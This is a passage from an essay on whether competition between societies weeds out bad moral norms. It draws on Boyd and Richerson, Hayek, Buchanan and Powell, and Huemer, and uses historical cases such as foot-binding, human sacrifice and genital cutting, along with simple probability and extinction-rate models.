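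### How punishment can keep almost any norm in place

Under Mackie's account, parents who bind their daughter's feet are doing the best they can in a bad situation, and nobody has to force them. Other norms require people to do things that would always do them more harm than good if nobody punished refusal. In "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992), Boyd and Richerson showed mathematically that punishment can keep such norms in place whether or not they help the group.

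In a hypothetical village of 50 households, each household must burn part of its harvest for the gods every year, losing 10 days' work. If one refuses, the other 49 shun it. Each household that stops helping and trading with the outcast loses a tenth of a day's work, while the outcast loses a full day's work for each household that shuns it. Any household that keeps dealing with an outcast becomes an outcast too.

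A household loses 10 days by burning its grain, but 49 if it refuses and is shunned. A neighbour who won't join in the shunning saves a tenth of a day but loses about 48 days when the others shun him too. No household can gain by being the only one to stop burning grain, although the village would save 500 days a year if everyone stopped. Because almost everyone obeys, the villagers seldom have to punish anybody, so enforcing the norm takes very little effort.

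The calculation does not include the gods. The same punishments would work if each household had to spend 10 days maintaining a canal, or hand over for sacrifice a slave it had worked 10 days to obtain. If the norm requires harming an outsider, the calculation does not include that harm either.

Such a norm is also harder to end than foot-binding in the earlier example. With these numbers, a household is better off refusing only if at least 36 of the other 49 already refuse. Real villages are less rigid, since outcasts can move away or help one another. The experiments that Smith reviewed suggest that people may also be less willing to punish than the model requires. But nothing in the model makes cruel norms less stable than kind ones.

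Competition might favour a village that maintains its canal over one that burns its grain. But it doesn't favour either of two norms that leave a group equally strong, even if one of them is horrible.

### Norms that travel with success

A harmful gene can become common because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so children tend to inherit both. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and norms can spread in a similar way. Suppose a society's weapons and organisation make it 30 per cent stronger than its neighbours, while a cruel norm makes it 5 per cent weaker, leaving it about 24 per cent stronger overall. If it conquers its neighbours and imposes its way of life on them, the cruel norm spreads too.

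The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire spread good and bad norms together. Francisco Pizarro's men had steel weapons and horses, and smallpox and a civil war had already weakened the empire when they captured its ruler in 1532. The Spanish church and government later suppressed human sacrifice, which had continued for decades after the empire fell. In 1598 a European miner found a ten-year-old girl still alive three days after she had been walled up in a funerary tower, as Spinney recounts in *Did human sacrifice drive complex societies*.

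The Spanish also brought the Inquisition to Peru, and in 1639 it burned eleven people in Lima for secretly practising Judaism. The Spanish forced Andean villages to send men to the silver mines of Potosí, adapting an Inca system of labour service to a much deadlier purpose. The conquest spread both the burning of heretics and the rejection of human sacrifice to Peru, but Pizarro won because of advantages such as horses, not because of either norm.

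Imitation can carry a bad norm in the same way. Infibulation is the most severe form of genital cutting, in which the cutter also closes most of the vaginal opening. Mackie notes that in nineteenth-century Sudan it followed the slave caravan routes, and suggests that raiders and traders helped spread it. Later, Arabic-speaking traders from the north settled among poorer peoples in the west and south, who took up infibulation to make their daughters more marriageable to the newcomers. In the town of Nyertete, it became universal within about twenty years of its introduction.

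Those traders had status because of their wealth and connections, and infibulation had not helped make them rich. Mackie's wider suggestion that genital cutting spread from the Red Sea coast is less certain. *Origins of genital mutilation/cutting* (Gibson, 2022) discusses research suggesting that such practices arose several times in the past 5,000 to 7,000 years.

A society that had the same weapons without the bad norm would be slightly stronger and might eventually win, but a thorough conquest leaves few places where such a society could develop.

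### What ended these practices?

Foot-binding has disappeared, human sacrifice is at most extremely rare, and genital cutting has become less common in many countries. A defender of the weeding-out argument can therefore argue that history eventually corrected these errors, but the changes support the argument only where competition between societies caused them, rather than law or persuasion.

Human sacrifice is the best example of a bad norm that conquest removed. The Spanish conquered both Peru and Mexico, and in Mexico sacrifice may have contributed to the defeat. Safranski argues that the Aztecs fought less effectively because they wanted to capture enemies alive for their altars. Peoples the Aztecs had raided for victims, above all the Tlaxcalans, also supplied most of the Spanish army. This terrible norm probably weakened the society that held it, although smallpox killed far more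 Aztecs than Spanish swords did.

Elsewhere rulers stopped the killing themselves. In Hawaii the young king and his father's most powerful widow abolished the system of taboos and temple rites in 1819, a few months before the first missionaries arrived. No foreign power had conquered the islands, though Hawaiians had been dealing with European and American ships for forty years. idw's *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, a set of questions and answers about the Austronesian study, suggests that sacrifice generally declined because rulers could rely on more formal methods of control once class systems were well established. If so, they gave up sacrifice when they no longer needed it, and kept the inequality it had helped to build.

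There is little sign that competition between societies has reduced genital cutting. *Factors associated with infibulation among girls who underwent female genital mutilation* cites research showing that the share of girls under 15 who were cut fell from 73.6 per cent in 1996 to 25.4 per cent in 2017 in West Africa, and from 71.4 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2016 in East Africa. The true decline may be smaller, because some peoples cut girls when they are older. The Arsi Oromo, for example, usually do it at 17 or 18, shortly before the wedding. In Nigeria, the rate among girls under 15 rose from 16.9 per cent in 2013 to 19.2 per cent in 2018, according to *Factors associated with the practice of and intention to perform female genital mutilation*.

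Persuasion seems to have helped in Senegal. In 1997 the women of the village of Malicounda publicly gave up cutting, and other villages followed with similar pledges. The women had reinvented the Chinese method without having heard of Mackie's theory. Senegal banned cutting in 1999. *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kandala and Komba, 2015) found that 28.1 per cent of women in a 2010–11 survey had been cut, but only 6.2 per cent of their daughters. Many of the daughters were still young, however. The pledges and the law also came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each achieved.

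Laws that a community opposes have often failed. In the seventeenth century, Catholic missionaries in Egypt forbade their converts to practise female genital cutting. Male converts refused to marry uncut women and went back to the Coptic Church, until the Vatican found a medical excuse for allowing the practice. When British officials tried to stop cutting among the Kikuyu of Kenya, the nationalist leader Jomo Kenyatta made defending it part of the struggle against colonial rule.

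A law can also change what people admit to more than what they do. In a 2010 survey of the Arsi Oromo, 90 per cent of married women said they had been cut, but only about a fifth said so in 2015. Gibson and colleagues attribute part of this fall to secrecy, because some women who reported being cut in the first survey denied it in the second. *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* also describes continuing private support for the practice in the region.

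Competition may still have mattered indirectly. People listened to missionaries, colonial governments and aid agencies partly because the countries behind them were rich and powerful. But the effect of rich outsiders' prestige depended on what those outsiders happened to believe. It spread infibulation in Sudan while it was helping to end foot-binding in China.

### Three kinds of moral error

Selection among societies tends to remove moral errors that weaken a society and spread those that strengthen it, however wrong they are. It has little effect on errors that make no noticeable difference to a society's competitive success.

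Selection works against an error that weakens a society, provided the society has rivals without the same error. The persecution of skilled minorities is a good example, and Aztec sacrifice may be another. The weeding-out argument is most convincing for such errors, though even these can spread for a time if the society that makes them has better weapons.

Moral errors can last indefinitely if they don't affect how well a society competes with others. Foot-binding probably had little such effect for most of its history. China was among the richest countries in the world for much of that time, and the Mongols and the Manchus, who did not bind feet, conquered it without ending the custom.

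Selection may also fail to remove norms that weaken a society only slightly. Geneticists have a rule of thumb that chance outweighs selection when a trait's effect is smaller than about one divided by the number of competitors. By that rule, if 50 states compete, selection has little effect on a norm that makes a state 1 per cent weaker. The rule was developed for genes, so it is only a rough guide for societies, but the cruel treatment of a small and powerless group could easily weaken a state by less than 1 per cent.

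Moral errors spread when they help a society compete with others. Seizing a weaker neighbour's land, for example, can bring in food, metals and soldiers. A state that gives up a profitable wrong while its rivals keep it, as Britain did with the slave trade, puts itself at a disadvantage.

Competition can start to work against a norm when circumstances change, as it did with slavery in the American South during the Civil War. If Turchin is right, human sacrifice may have helped chiefs control a small island but become a liability in a large empire. It was equally wrong in both places, but competition would have worked against it only in the empire.

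## Is a norm's survival evidence that it is right?

People often trust a norm that has lasted for a thousand years, or at least hesitate to give it up, because it has survived wars, famines and many changes of ruler. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed a theory from this hesitation. Because his theory relies on competition between groups, it is the natural place to look for a defence of old norms based on their survival.

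### Hayek's defence of inherited rules

Hayek argues in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) that people adopted many useful practices by accident or for reasons unrelated to their later benefits, and that these practices lasted because the groups that followed them prevailed over others. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) applies this argument to the rules about private property, honesty, contracts and trade, which often go against instincts that suited life in small bands. For example, a merchant sells grain to strangers in another city even though a neighbour would like it for free. Few people understood why the rules helped, and many resented them, but the groups that followed them became richer and more numerous.

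Hayek respected these rules because nobody can know more than a tiny share of the millions of particular facts that a large society depends on, such as which field floods in spring or which customer pays late. A rule that has lasted for many generations may be well adapted to facts that nobody could list. If a critic can't see what the rule is for, that is weak evidence against it, because the people who have benefited from it couldn't have explained it either, and nobody can reconstruct all the tests it has passed. The "fatal conceit" of Hayek's title is the belief that people can design a better order by reason alone. He was thinking mainly of socialists who wanted to plan whole economies.

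Hayek writes that people may use reason to examine and reject inherited morals, provided they do so cautiously and piece by piece. He thought each rule should be judged by how well it works with the others. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *More Fatal Conceits* that Hayek believed new factual knowledge had already removed part of the basis for traditional sexual morality, and that he expected substantial changes there.

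Hayek's own account of economic history includes many old rules that people were right to break. Lending at interest, competing with fellow craftsmen and bartering with outsiders all violated custom at first, and he credits the people who did these things with making modern economies possible. The bans on interest were very old, and anyone who trusted them because of their age would have helped to keep people poor. Hayek could answer that competition eventually favoured the societies that allowed lending, but this is little help to someone living under an old rule, who cannot tell whether competition is about to remove it.

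### Useful or right?

A norm's survival might be evidence that it is useful or that it is morally right. Hayek argues mostly for usefulness. He denies that whatever group selection produces must be good, and remarks that cockroaches have also survived for a very long time without having moral value. He claims that the world could not feed its present population without property, contracts and markets, and that giving them up would therefore condemn a large part of humanity to poverty and death.

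If he is right, there is a strong moral reason to keep those rules, because people would die without them. But that reason would be just as strong if somebody had invented the rules last year.

Some of Hayek's admirers saw the difficulty. One of the economists who met him in August 1982 to discuss a draft of *The Fatal Conceit* writes in *Hayek and the Forces of History* that even people who share much of Hayek's vision may be unable to share his apparent faith that evolution works for the good. *The Evolution of the Market* similarly objects that evolution's purpose, if it has one, is replication, and that something's ability to replicate itself is not an adequate reason to leave it alone.

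It is also unclear whether the rules Hayek admired are useful in his sense. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morality does too little to hold groups together, and that Hayek underestimated how much groups need the tribal goals he wanted them to outgrow. If so, some of the norms he most wanted to protect could lose the kind of competition he thought had produced them.

### How invalid norms last

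In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply at length to people who use cultural evolution to defend the moral status quo. They call a norm invalid if it has no sound moral justification, and argue that invalid norms evolve and persist as readily as valid ones.

Some bad moral norms, such as hostility to outsiders, persist because they have helped groups compete. Others helped once but no longer do. A herder in a lawless region had good reason to answer every insult with violence, because a reputation for revenge kept thieves away from his animals. Livestock herders were the main early settlers of the American South, and southerners are still more likely than northerners to respond violently to an insult, although police and courts now protect their property.

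A norm can also last because it suits the people in charge. Colonial governments designed courts and police forces to protect their own property and suppress the population. After independence, many of the new rulers kept these institutions because they now found them useful. Duelling, by contrast, lasted because a man who refused to fight was disgraced, even after most duellists had recognised that the practice was destructive. Families who refused foot-binding similarly risked their daughters' marriage prospects.

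Buchanan and Powell conclude that a norm's persistence is not even prima facie evidence that it does any good. This goes too far, because their examples show that harmful norms often survive, but useful norms might still survive more often. Plenty of bad restaurants stay open for years, but a restaurant open for twenty years is probably a somewhat better choice than one picked at random.

They are more convincing in answering the fear that norms depend on one another so closely that removing one may bring down the rest. Selection can improve a system only if its parts can change separately and in small steps. If every change to a society's norms were disastrous, those norms could not have adapted, and we would have no reason to think them well adapted now. So a conservative can't claim both that selection has finely tuned our norms and that any change will ruin them.

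Buchanan and Powell accept that dropping a norm can have unforeseen bad effects, because a norm may do good in ways that are hard to see, especially in an unjust society. They suggest that shaming unmarried mothers, cruel as it is, might protect women on the whole where a mother without a husband gets no support. They propose trying a change on a small scale first, as when a few jurisdictions allowed same-sex marriage before others did. Such a trial is better evidence of what the norm does now than its long survival, which mostly reflects what it did for somebody in the past.

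### How much should survival change our minds?

The disagreement between Hayek and his critics is easier to settle when we state it as a question about probability. Survival supports the view that a norm is right only to the extent that right norms survive more often than wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how much:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a right norm survives / chance that a wrong norm survives).

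Suppose we know nothing about a norm and give it a 50 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that 50 per cent of right norms survive and 40 per cent of wrong ones do. Out of 100 right norms and 100 wrong ones, 50 right and 40 wrong norms will survive. A surviving norm therefore has a 50 in 90 chance of being right, or about 56 per cent, which is only 6 percentage points higher than before. The other 50 right norms and 60 wrong ones die out, so a norm that died out has about a 45 per cent chance of having been right.

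Hayek's defenders might object that an old norm has passed many tests. If it had passed ten independent tests like this one, the probability that it was right would rise from 50 to about 90 per cent. This is probably the best reason to give more credit to very old norms. But the tests are not independent if the norm survives each one for the same reason, and that reason may have nothing to do with whether it is right.

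Suppose that a norm's survival depends only on whether it makes a society more powerful. In any one era, norms that bring power have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the others have a 20 per cent chance. Suppose too that there are 100 right norms and 100 wrong ones, and that 50 of each bring power. Then 50 right norms survive (40 that bring power and 10 that don't), and so do 50 wrong ones. A surviving norm has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the same as any norm had at the start. Its survival is evidence that it brings power, since 80 of the 100 survivors do, but not that it is right.

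Now suppose that 60 of the 100 right norms bring power, but only 40 of the 100 wrong ones do. After one era, 56 right norms and 44 wrong ones remain, so a survivor has a 56 per cent chance of being right. After ten eras, almost every remaining norm is one that brings power, and about 60 per cent of those are right. However long a norm lasts, its chance of being right never rises above 60 per cent. If wrong norms are instead *more* likely to bring power, as may be true of norms about seizing a weak neighbour's land, then survival is evidence that a norm is wrong.

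These figures are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to estimate. Researchers would need a list of past norms that included those that vanished without a record, and a way to tell which norms were right without looking at which had survived. The practices that nearly everyone now condemns are a small sample, but they suggest that bad norms can last a long time. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in most large societies, and human sacrifice and genital cutting lasted for many centuries.

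### Are liberal values spreading because they are true?

The last few centuries look more promising. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the world has been moving towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that those values are correct. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual, and opposition to needless violence and coercion.

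Huemer is a moral realist, meaning he thinks there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes or feels. He is answering debunking arguments, which hold that a belief is unsupported because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. For example, if people condemn incest only because natural selection made them disgusted by it, their condemnation is evidence about their ancestors' reproductive success, not about morality.

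Huemer's evidence covers a wide range of practices. Murder in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery was once legal in many societies and is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but about half are now. Torture, gruesome executions, racial segregation and empires have lost most of their defenders. Huemer thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if each of these changes had a separate cause, because they fit one moral outlook, have continued for centuries and have affected nearly every country.

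Huemer attributes the change to reformers. A few people in each generation are a little less biased than those around them and notice some of their society's errors. They rarely reach the whole truth, because it is hard to think very differently from one's own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not for tolerating atheists. Huemer says reformers tend to win in the long run because they argue better and are more often writers, professors or political leaders. The next generation then starts from a better position and can see the remaining errors.

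Even if this is true, it does not support the weeding-out argument, because Huemer counts competition between groups as one of the sources of moral error. Groups that taught their members to put their own group first grew at the expense of groups that did not, and he regards the resulting loyalty as a bias that liberal thinkers have had to overcome. In his account, people correct their norms by thinking about them, which they could do even if no society ever failed.

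Reasoning and selection can work together, however. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in their review of Buchanan and Powell's book, point out that researchers on cultural evolution already count deliberate reasoning as one source of the new norms that selection acts on. They add that victories such as the abolition of slavery look sudden only if we ignore the long evolution of the norms and institutions that made them possible. This gives selection a larger role than Huemer allows, but it does not show that selection favors reformers who are right.

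The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra Huemer On Morals*, doubts that a long trend shows anything about moral truth. By 1750 European countries had spent three centuries colonising the rest of the world, so somebody who reasoned like Huemer could have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism and that colonialism was therefore right. Alexander also points out that important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, and nobody thinks they have discovered the objectively correct thing to wear. They copied one another, and countries have copied constitutions and laws in the same way.

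Huemer could fairly reply to the comparison with 1750 that his trend is much broader than colonialism, covering many issues with no obvious connection except a moral one. But a broad trend can also have a single cause unrelated to truth, and Alexander suggests growing wealth. He quotes Hanson's claim that richer nations score higher on one of the two main dimensions along which national values differ, and that a nation's score jumps when its wealth does. Wealth can also reduce what people give up by behaving well. Alexander observes that support for slavery in the United States was strongest where cotton would grow, so northerners gave up very little by opposing it.

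Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, gives a fuller alternative explanation for the spread of liberal values. First, many people support these values out of self-interest. A peasant needs no insight into moral truth to prefer a society in which lords may not beat him. Second, as societies become richer and more advanced, they get better at suppressing violence, and people who live in safety find it easier to feel empathy for others. Cofnas argues that beliefs formed through empathy are open to a debunking argument too, because evolution gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth. He concludes that the spread of liberal values supports neither Huemer's realism nor its denial.

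In a related explanation, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends equal concern beyond one's own group, a luxury good, because it becomes widespread and stable only where life is safe and fairly prosperous. When people believe that outsiders threaten them with violence, disease or competition for resources, they become more hostile again. Huemer's explanation predicts something different. If people had discovered that persecution is wrong, as scientists discovered the age of the Earth, we would expect most of them to go on knowing it during a depression. Many Germans in the 1930s came to accept treatment of Jews that they would previously have thought immoral. One such reversal does not refute a trend of several centuries, but it is easier to explain if tolerance depends heavily on safety and prosperity.

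But explaining a belief by wealth or safety does not automatically debunk it. People who are not afraid or hungry may be better judges of how to treat strangers, just as people read more accurately in good light. Or comfort may simply change what they like, as it changes their taste in food. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know whether comfortable people make more accurate moral judgements. The obvious way to check is to compare their judgements with our own, but this is circular because ours are mostly those of comfortable people too. The trend towards liberal values is therefore some evidence for them, but less than Huemer thinks, because we would expect much of the trend even if he were wrong about moral truth.

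Sauer, who also believes in moral progress, rejects Huemer's argument for another reason. He thinks societies have always agreed on a good deal of basic morality, so there is much less convergence for moral truth to explain.

### Could selection track moral truth?

Cofnas also describes a way selection *could* have led people towards moral truth. It depends on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that, in early human bands, majority coalitions agreed on rules and forced everyone to follow them.

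Suppose a band decides that no hunter may keep a whole carcass for himself, and punishes those who do. Hunters who cannot restrain themselves will tend to have fewer surviving children, and over many generations people will evolve something like a conscience. Boehm calls this social selection. It differs from ordinary natural selection because the band chose the rule for a reason. If people in such bands could work out some moral truths by thinking, and enforced rules based on them, those truths would gradually have shaped human moral instincts. Cofnas calls this possibility realist social selection, and notes some evidence for it. Early humans seem to have deliberately designed rules to protect individual freedom and promote their common interests.

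Even so, he thinks it probably did not happen. In his account, people enforce the norms that serve what they see as their interests, and which norms win depends largely on the balance of power between factions. If this explains the rules, there is no need to suppose that anyone detected a moral truth. One can accept that conclusion without sharing Cofnas's further view that there are no objective moral truths. Even if the band's rule was right, the band might have chosen it simply because most members wanted more meat.

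Even if realist social selection happened, it could only preserve moral knowledge that somebody had already reached by reasoning. It would also have preserved the band's mistakes, because punishment can keep almost any norm in place.

This is close to the philosopher Sharon Street's 2006 dilemma for moral realists. Street was writing about how natural selection shaped people's basic tendencies to value things, but her reasoning also applies to selection on learned norms. If selection on norms has no connection with independent moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the surviving norms were true. If there is a connection, realists have to explain how a norm's truth helped it survive, and there is usually a simpler explanation. A rule against killing one's neighbours probably spread because groups whose members killed one another fell apart. Adding that the rule is also true does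 not improve this explanation.

The dilemma has no force against norms that people adopted because of good arguments, if there are any. It also matters much less to someone who judges norms by what people would approve of after long, well-informed reflection, because what people would approve of is connected with what makes their lives go well, and that might well have affected how their societies fared.

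### Whose welfare does competition reflect?

A defender of the weeding-out argument can use that connection to answer the dilemma. Norms that leave people healthy, safe and well fed tend to produce larger and more productive societies, and norms that make people miserable cause unrest. Selection therefore favors norms that promote welfare. Since almost every moral theory says that people's welfare matters, a norm's survival is some evidence that it is right.

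A norm can survive because it makes a group larger or stronger, even if it leaves the group's members worse off. If one way of life lets a valley support 2,000 people in poor health and another supports 1,000 in good health, the larger group will usually win a fight over the next valley. Something like this may have happened when farmers replaced foragers, since skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. Hayek himself writes that the rules he defends allowed the human population to grow immensely, but that he is less certain they made individuals happier.

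Competition also reflects some people's welfare much more than other people's. Consider a society of 90 citizens and 10 slaves that adopts a harsher system of forced labour. Each citizen gains 1 unit of welfare and each slave loses 20. Total welfare changes by

(90 × 1) − (10 × 20) = −110,

so if everyone matters equally, the change is clearly for the worse. But suppose that a slave's misery weakens the society only a tenth as much as the same amount of misery for a citizen would, because slaves do not serve in the army and overseers can keep them working. The effect on the society's strength is then

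(90 × 1) − (10 × 20 × 0.1) = +70,

and selection favours the harsher system. The result depends on the tenth, of course. At anything above 0.45, the slaves' suffering would cost the society more strength than the citizens' comfort added. The same system could therefore pay in peacetime and fail in a war in which slaves could run away to the enemy.

Foreigners are in an even worse position than slaves. A society's success in a contest depends on its strength relative to its rivals, so damage to a rival can help as much as a gain at home. A raid that gains the raiders 50 units of welfare and deprives their victims of 200 leaves humanity 150 units worse off, but it benefits the raiders both directly and by weakening a rival, as long as the victims cannot retaliate. The welfare of rivals counts against a norm, because a norm that protected them would leave them stronger. Trade can reverse this,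 since a prosperous neighbour buys more and has more to sell, but only where both sides expect to gain more from trade than from conquest.

Farm animals affect which norms survive only through what they produce. A hen suffers in a tiny cage, but if her eggs cost less to produce than those of a hen in a field, competition favours the cage. Future people are left out too, because a society that exhausts its soil may defeat its neighbours long before its descendants go hungry.

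A norm's survival is more closely linked to welfare where norms spread through imitation and migration because, as Sauer argues, people's values then become selection pressures. But only people who are free to choose have this influence.

The welfare reply therefore succeeds for some norms and fails for others. Rules against murder, theft and broken promises among people who depend on one another mostly benefit everyone whose welfare affects the group's strength. If right norms of this sort are twice as likely to survive as wrong ones, survival raises the probability that such a norm is right from 50 to 67 per cent. For norms about how to treat powerless people, right and wrong norms may be almost equally likely to survive, in which case survival would be almost no evidence either way. If wrong norms about the treatment of rivals are twice as likely to survive as right ones, the survival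 of such a norm should lower our confidence that it is right from 50 to 33 per cent.

Nobody knows the true ratios, but their order seems fairly secure. Survival is therefore least helpful for judging norms that affect powerless people and foreigners. People most need a check on their opinions about these norms, because a society is most likely to overlook the interests of those groups.

### If morality is whatever lets groups cooperate

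Some people think that a norm is right if it helps people live and work together, and that morality has no deeper standard. On this view, survival is much better evidence that a norm is right. Groups that cooperate well tend to outlast groups that do not, so a norm that has lasted in successful groups has probably helped them cooperate, or at least not hindered them much.

The cooperative view makes the inference easier by changing what it means for a norm to be right, but it also has implications that many of its supporters would dislike. Buchanan and Powell suggest that some apparently pointless rules, such as the biblical ban on boiling a young goat in its mother's milk, helped to mark who belonged to a group or trained people to obey. Those rules would have been right, on the cooperative view, for the people who followed them. A rule that helped slaveholders work together to catch runaways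 might also have been right for slaveholders on this view, if only cooperation among them counts.

A supporter can avoid the last result by saying that morality is what allows *everyone* to cooperate, including slaves and foreigners. This view is more attractive, but it brings back the original problem. A norm can help one society defeat another without helping the two cooperate, so its survival may show only that it was good for the winners.

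## How fast does selection act, and is it still acting?

Even if competition favours better norms, the weeding-out argument fails unless it does so soon enough to matter. The speed of selection depends mostly on how often groups fail and on whether other groups can copy the successful ones before the failing ones disappear.

### Clan wars in New Guinea

The best-known estimate comes from New Guinea, where ethnographers recorded wars between small farming groups before any state had stopped the fighting. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used such records to work out how often groups died out. They concluded that a norm that helps its group would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a population.

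Among the Mae Enga, a people of the New Guinea highlands, about 35 per cent of men died in war. A clan that lost to a neighbour usually broke up, and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. According to Turchin, 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across New Guinea's ethnic groups, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the same research for a lower figure of 10 per cent every 25 years.

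A simple model turns these rates into times. Suppose that only groups without some helpful norm die out, that a share e of them does so in each generation, and that the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a group has the norm then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e) every generation. For the norm to go from 10 per cent of groups to 90 per cent, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. The number of years this takes is

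25 × ln 81 / −ln(1 − e).

| Share of groups dying out per 25 years | Years for the norm to go from 10% to 90% of groups | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | about 6,800 | Turchin |
| 10% | about 1,040 | Zhang and Mace |
| 16.7% (median) | about 600 | Turchin |
| 31.3% (highest) | about 290 | Turchin |

The two middle rows come close to the published estimate of 500 to 1,000 years, so it doesn't much matter which of the two rates is right.

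The model overstates how fast selection acts, though, because groups with a helpful norm lose wars too. If 10 per cent of the groups without the norm and 8 per cent of the groups with it die out in each generation, the change takes about 5,000 years instead of 1,040. A norm that begins in one group out of a thousand also needs another 1,100 years to reach a tenth of the groups, even if only groups without it die out, at 10 per cent per generation. In practice, a single lost battle could end it before then.

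Nobody observed a norm spreading this way in New Guinea. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, say the records contain little information about which norms the wars might have favoured. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on how fast norms could spread this way, calculated from how often groups failed.

They consider the Nuer a more informative case. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced Nuer success to their customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. These customs helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes than the Dinka and so bring more men to a fight. The Nuer took over much Dinka land within about a century, far faster than the New Guinea estimate suggests. But they spread a rule about cattle and marriage that happened to produce bigger war parties, and it is hard to see this as the correction of a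 moral error.

### Clans die more often than cultures

When a clan dies, most of its norms usually survive in neighbouring clans. Neighbouring Mae Enga clans speak the same dialect and follow much the same customs. Similarly, the Kenyan clans that Handley and Mathew studied differed far less from one another than whole ethnic groups did. War can eliminate a norm that every clan shares only if the whole people loses to outsiders.

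Turchin thinks language groups in New Guinea seldom destroyed one another. The island has more than 1,000 languages, many with only a few hundred speakers, and he takes their number as a sign of this. He thinks the fighting was intense but too small in scale to produce larger or better organised societies.

The large number of languages in New Guinea does not by itself prove Turchin's account, because new languages could have formed as fast as old ones died. But small language groups seem to have been a stable feature of New Guinea for a long time, which fits his account better than it fits rapid turnover.

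He attributes the difference in scale to the land. Mountains and thick forest protect small peoples from conquest, which is why many languages survive in the Caucasus. On the open grassland between Ukraine and Mongolia, one people could expand across thousands of kilometres. Speakers of Iranian languages dominated the steppe three thousand years ago, Turkic and Mongolic nomads replaced them in the Middle Ages, and Russians later spread east along its northern edge. Selection among whole cultures was much stronger there, and it favoured the peoples who were best at mounted warfare.

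Selection has even fewer extinctions to act on among large states than among clans, because large states are rarer and last longer. Suppose that a state with a bad norm has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in any year, and so lasts 200 years on average, while a state without it has a 0.4 per cent chance and lasts 250. If survivors replace the states that fall, as in the clan model, the better norm takes about 4,400 years, nearly the age of the Great Pyramid, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of states.

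Suppose a norm doubled a state's yearly risk of collapse, from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. These figures are invented, but they are in line with the lifespans of premodern states. Even then, the norm would take about 1,100 years to fall from 90 per cent of states to 10 per cent. If moral errors disappear faster than this, the main cause must be something other than the collapse of states.

### Copying can be much faster

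A society can copy a better norm without waiting for any society to fail. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), showed mathematically that norms that benefit a group can spread rapidly by imitation under plausible conditions. Imitation also lets a society combine good norms that arose in different places, which conquest rarely does.

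Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, illustrates Boyd and Richerson's model with heavy drinking, which harms people in the long run but attracts some who care too little about the future. Puritans make drinking less attractive by disapproving of it. Puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so each community tends to settle on one attitude. The puritan communities have fewer drinkers and are better off on the whole, and where communities mix, people copy whoever is doing best. Puritanism therefore spreads without any community dying out.

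Collins doubts that this is group selection, since a norm catches on in a new community only if people there gain from it individually. If he is right, this helps to explain the speed, because a norm that benefits its new followers can spread without war. People who copy the norm become healthier, but also less tolerant of their neighbours.

To compare imitation with extinction, suppose that every year each group without a helpful norm looks at one other group at random. If that group has the norm, the first group has a 5 per cent chance of adopting it. The norm then goes from 10 to 90 per cent of groups in about 90 years. With a 1 per cent chance it takes about 440 years, which is still less time than extinction would take at the median rate in New Guinea.

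Real societies have sometimes copied much faster than that. After a new government took power in Japan in 1868, a handful of officials remade the country's main institutions in about twenty years. The government sent many of its leading members to tour the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873. It introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873. It modelled its navy on Britain's and its army at first on France's, but later turned to German advisers for the army, partly because Prussia had beaten France in 1871. By 1889 Japan had a constitution that drew heavily on Prussia's.

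Japan's imitation of the West was rapid selection among societies, and its moral results were mixed. In 1871 the government abolished the legal status of Japan's hereditary outcastes, who had done despised work such as tanning, but discrimination against their descendants continued. Japan also copied the European practice of taking colonies, acquiring Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. The Japanese were looking for what had made the Western powers strong, and conquering weaker countries seemed to be part of it.

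In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault tested the general belief that culture changes quickly by comparing rates of change in human technologies and animals' bodies. He found that technologies changed faster, even after he adjusted for how long each species takes to reproduce. He also found that measured rates are higher over shorter periods, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out over longer ones. Part of the impression that customs now change faster than ever may come from measuring recent change in decades and ancient change in centuries.

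Perreault measured technology, which may change faster than morals, but norms can also adapt quickly when circumstances require it. *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) gives the example of the sweet potato, an American plant that grows well in cool weather. It reached the New Guinea highlands only a few centuries ago. The Enga developed new marriage practices over the following 250 to 300 years, as farming changed and people moved. That is less than half the time we would expect from the median extinction rate.

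Selection is fast only if people reliably move towards whatever works better, so a high rate of change does not mean that selection is fast. Hemlines, for example, go up and down every few years without any society gaining or losing by it.

### What outsiders can see

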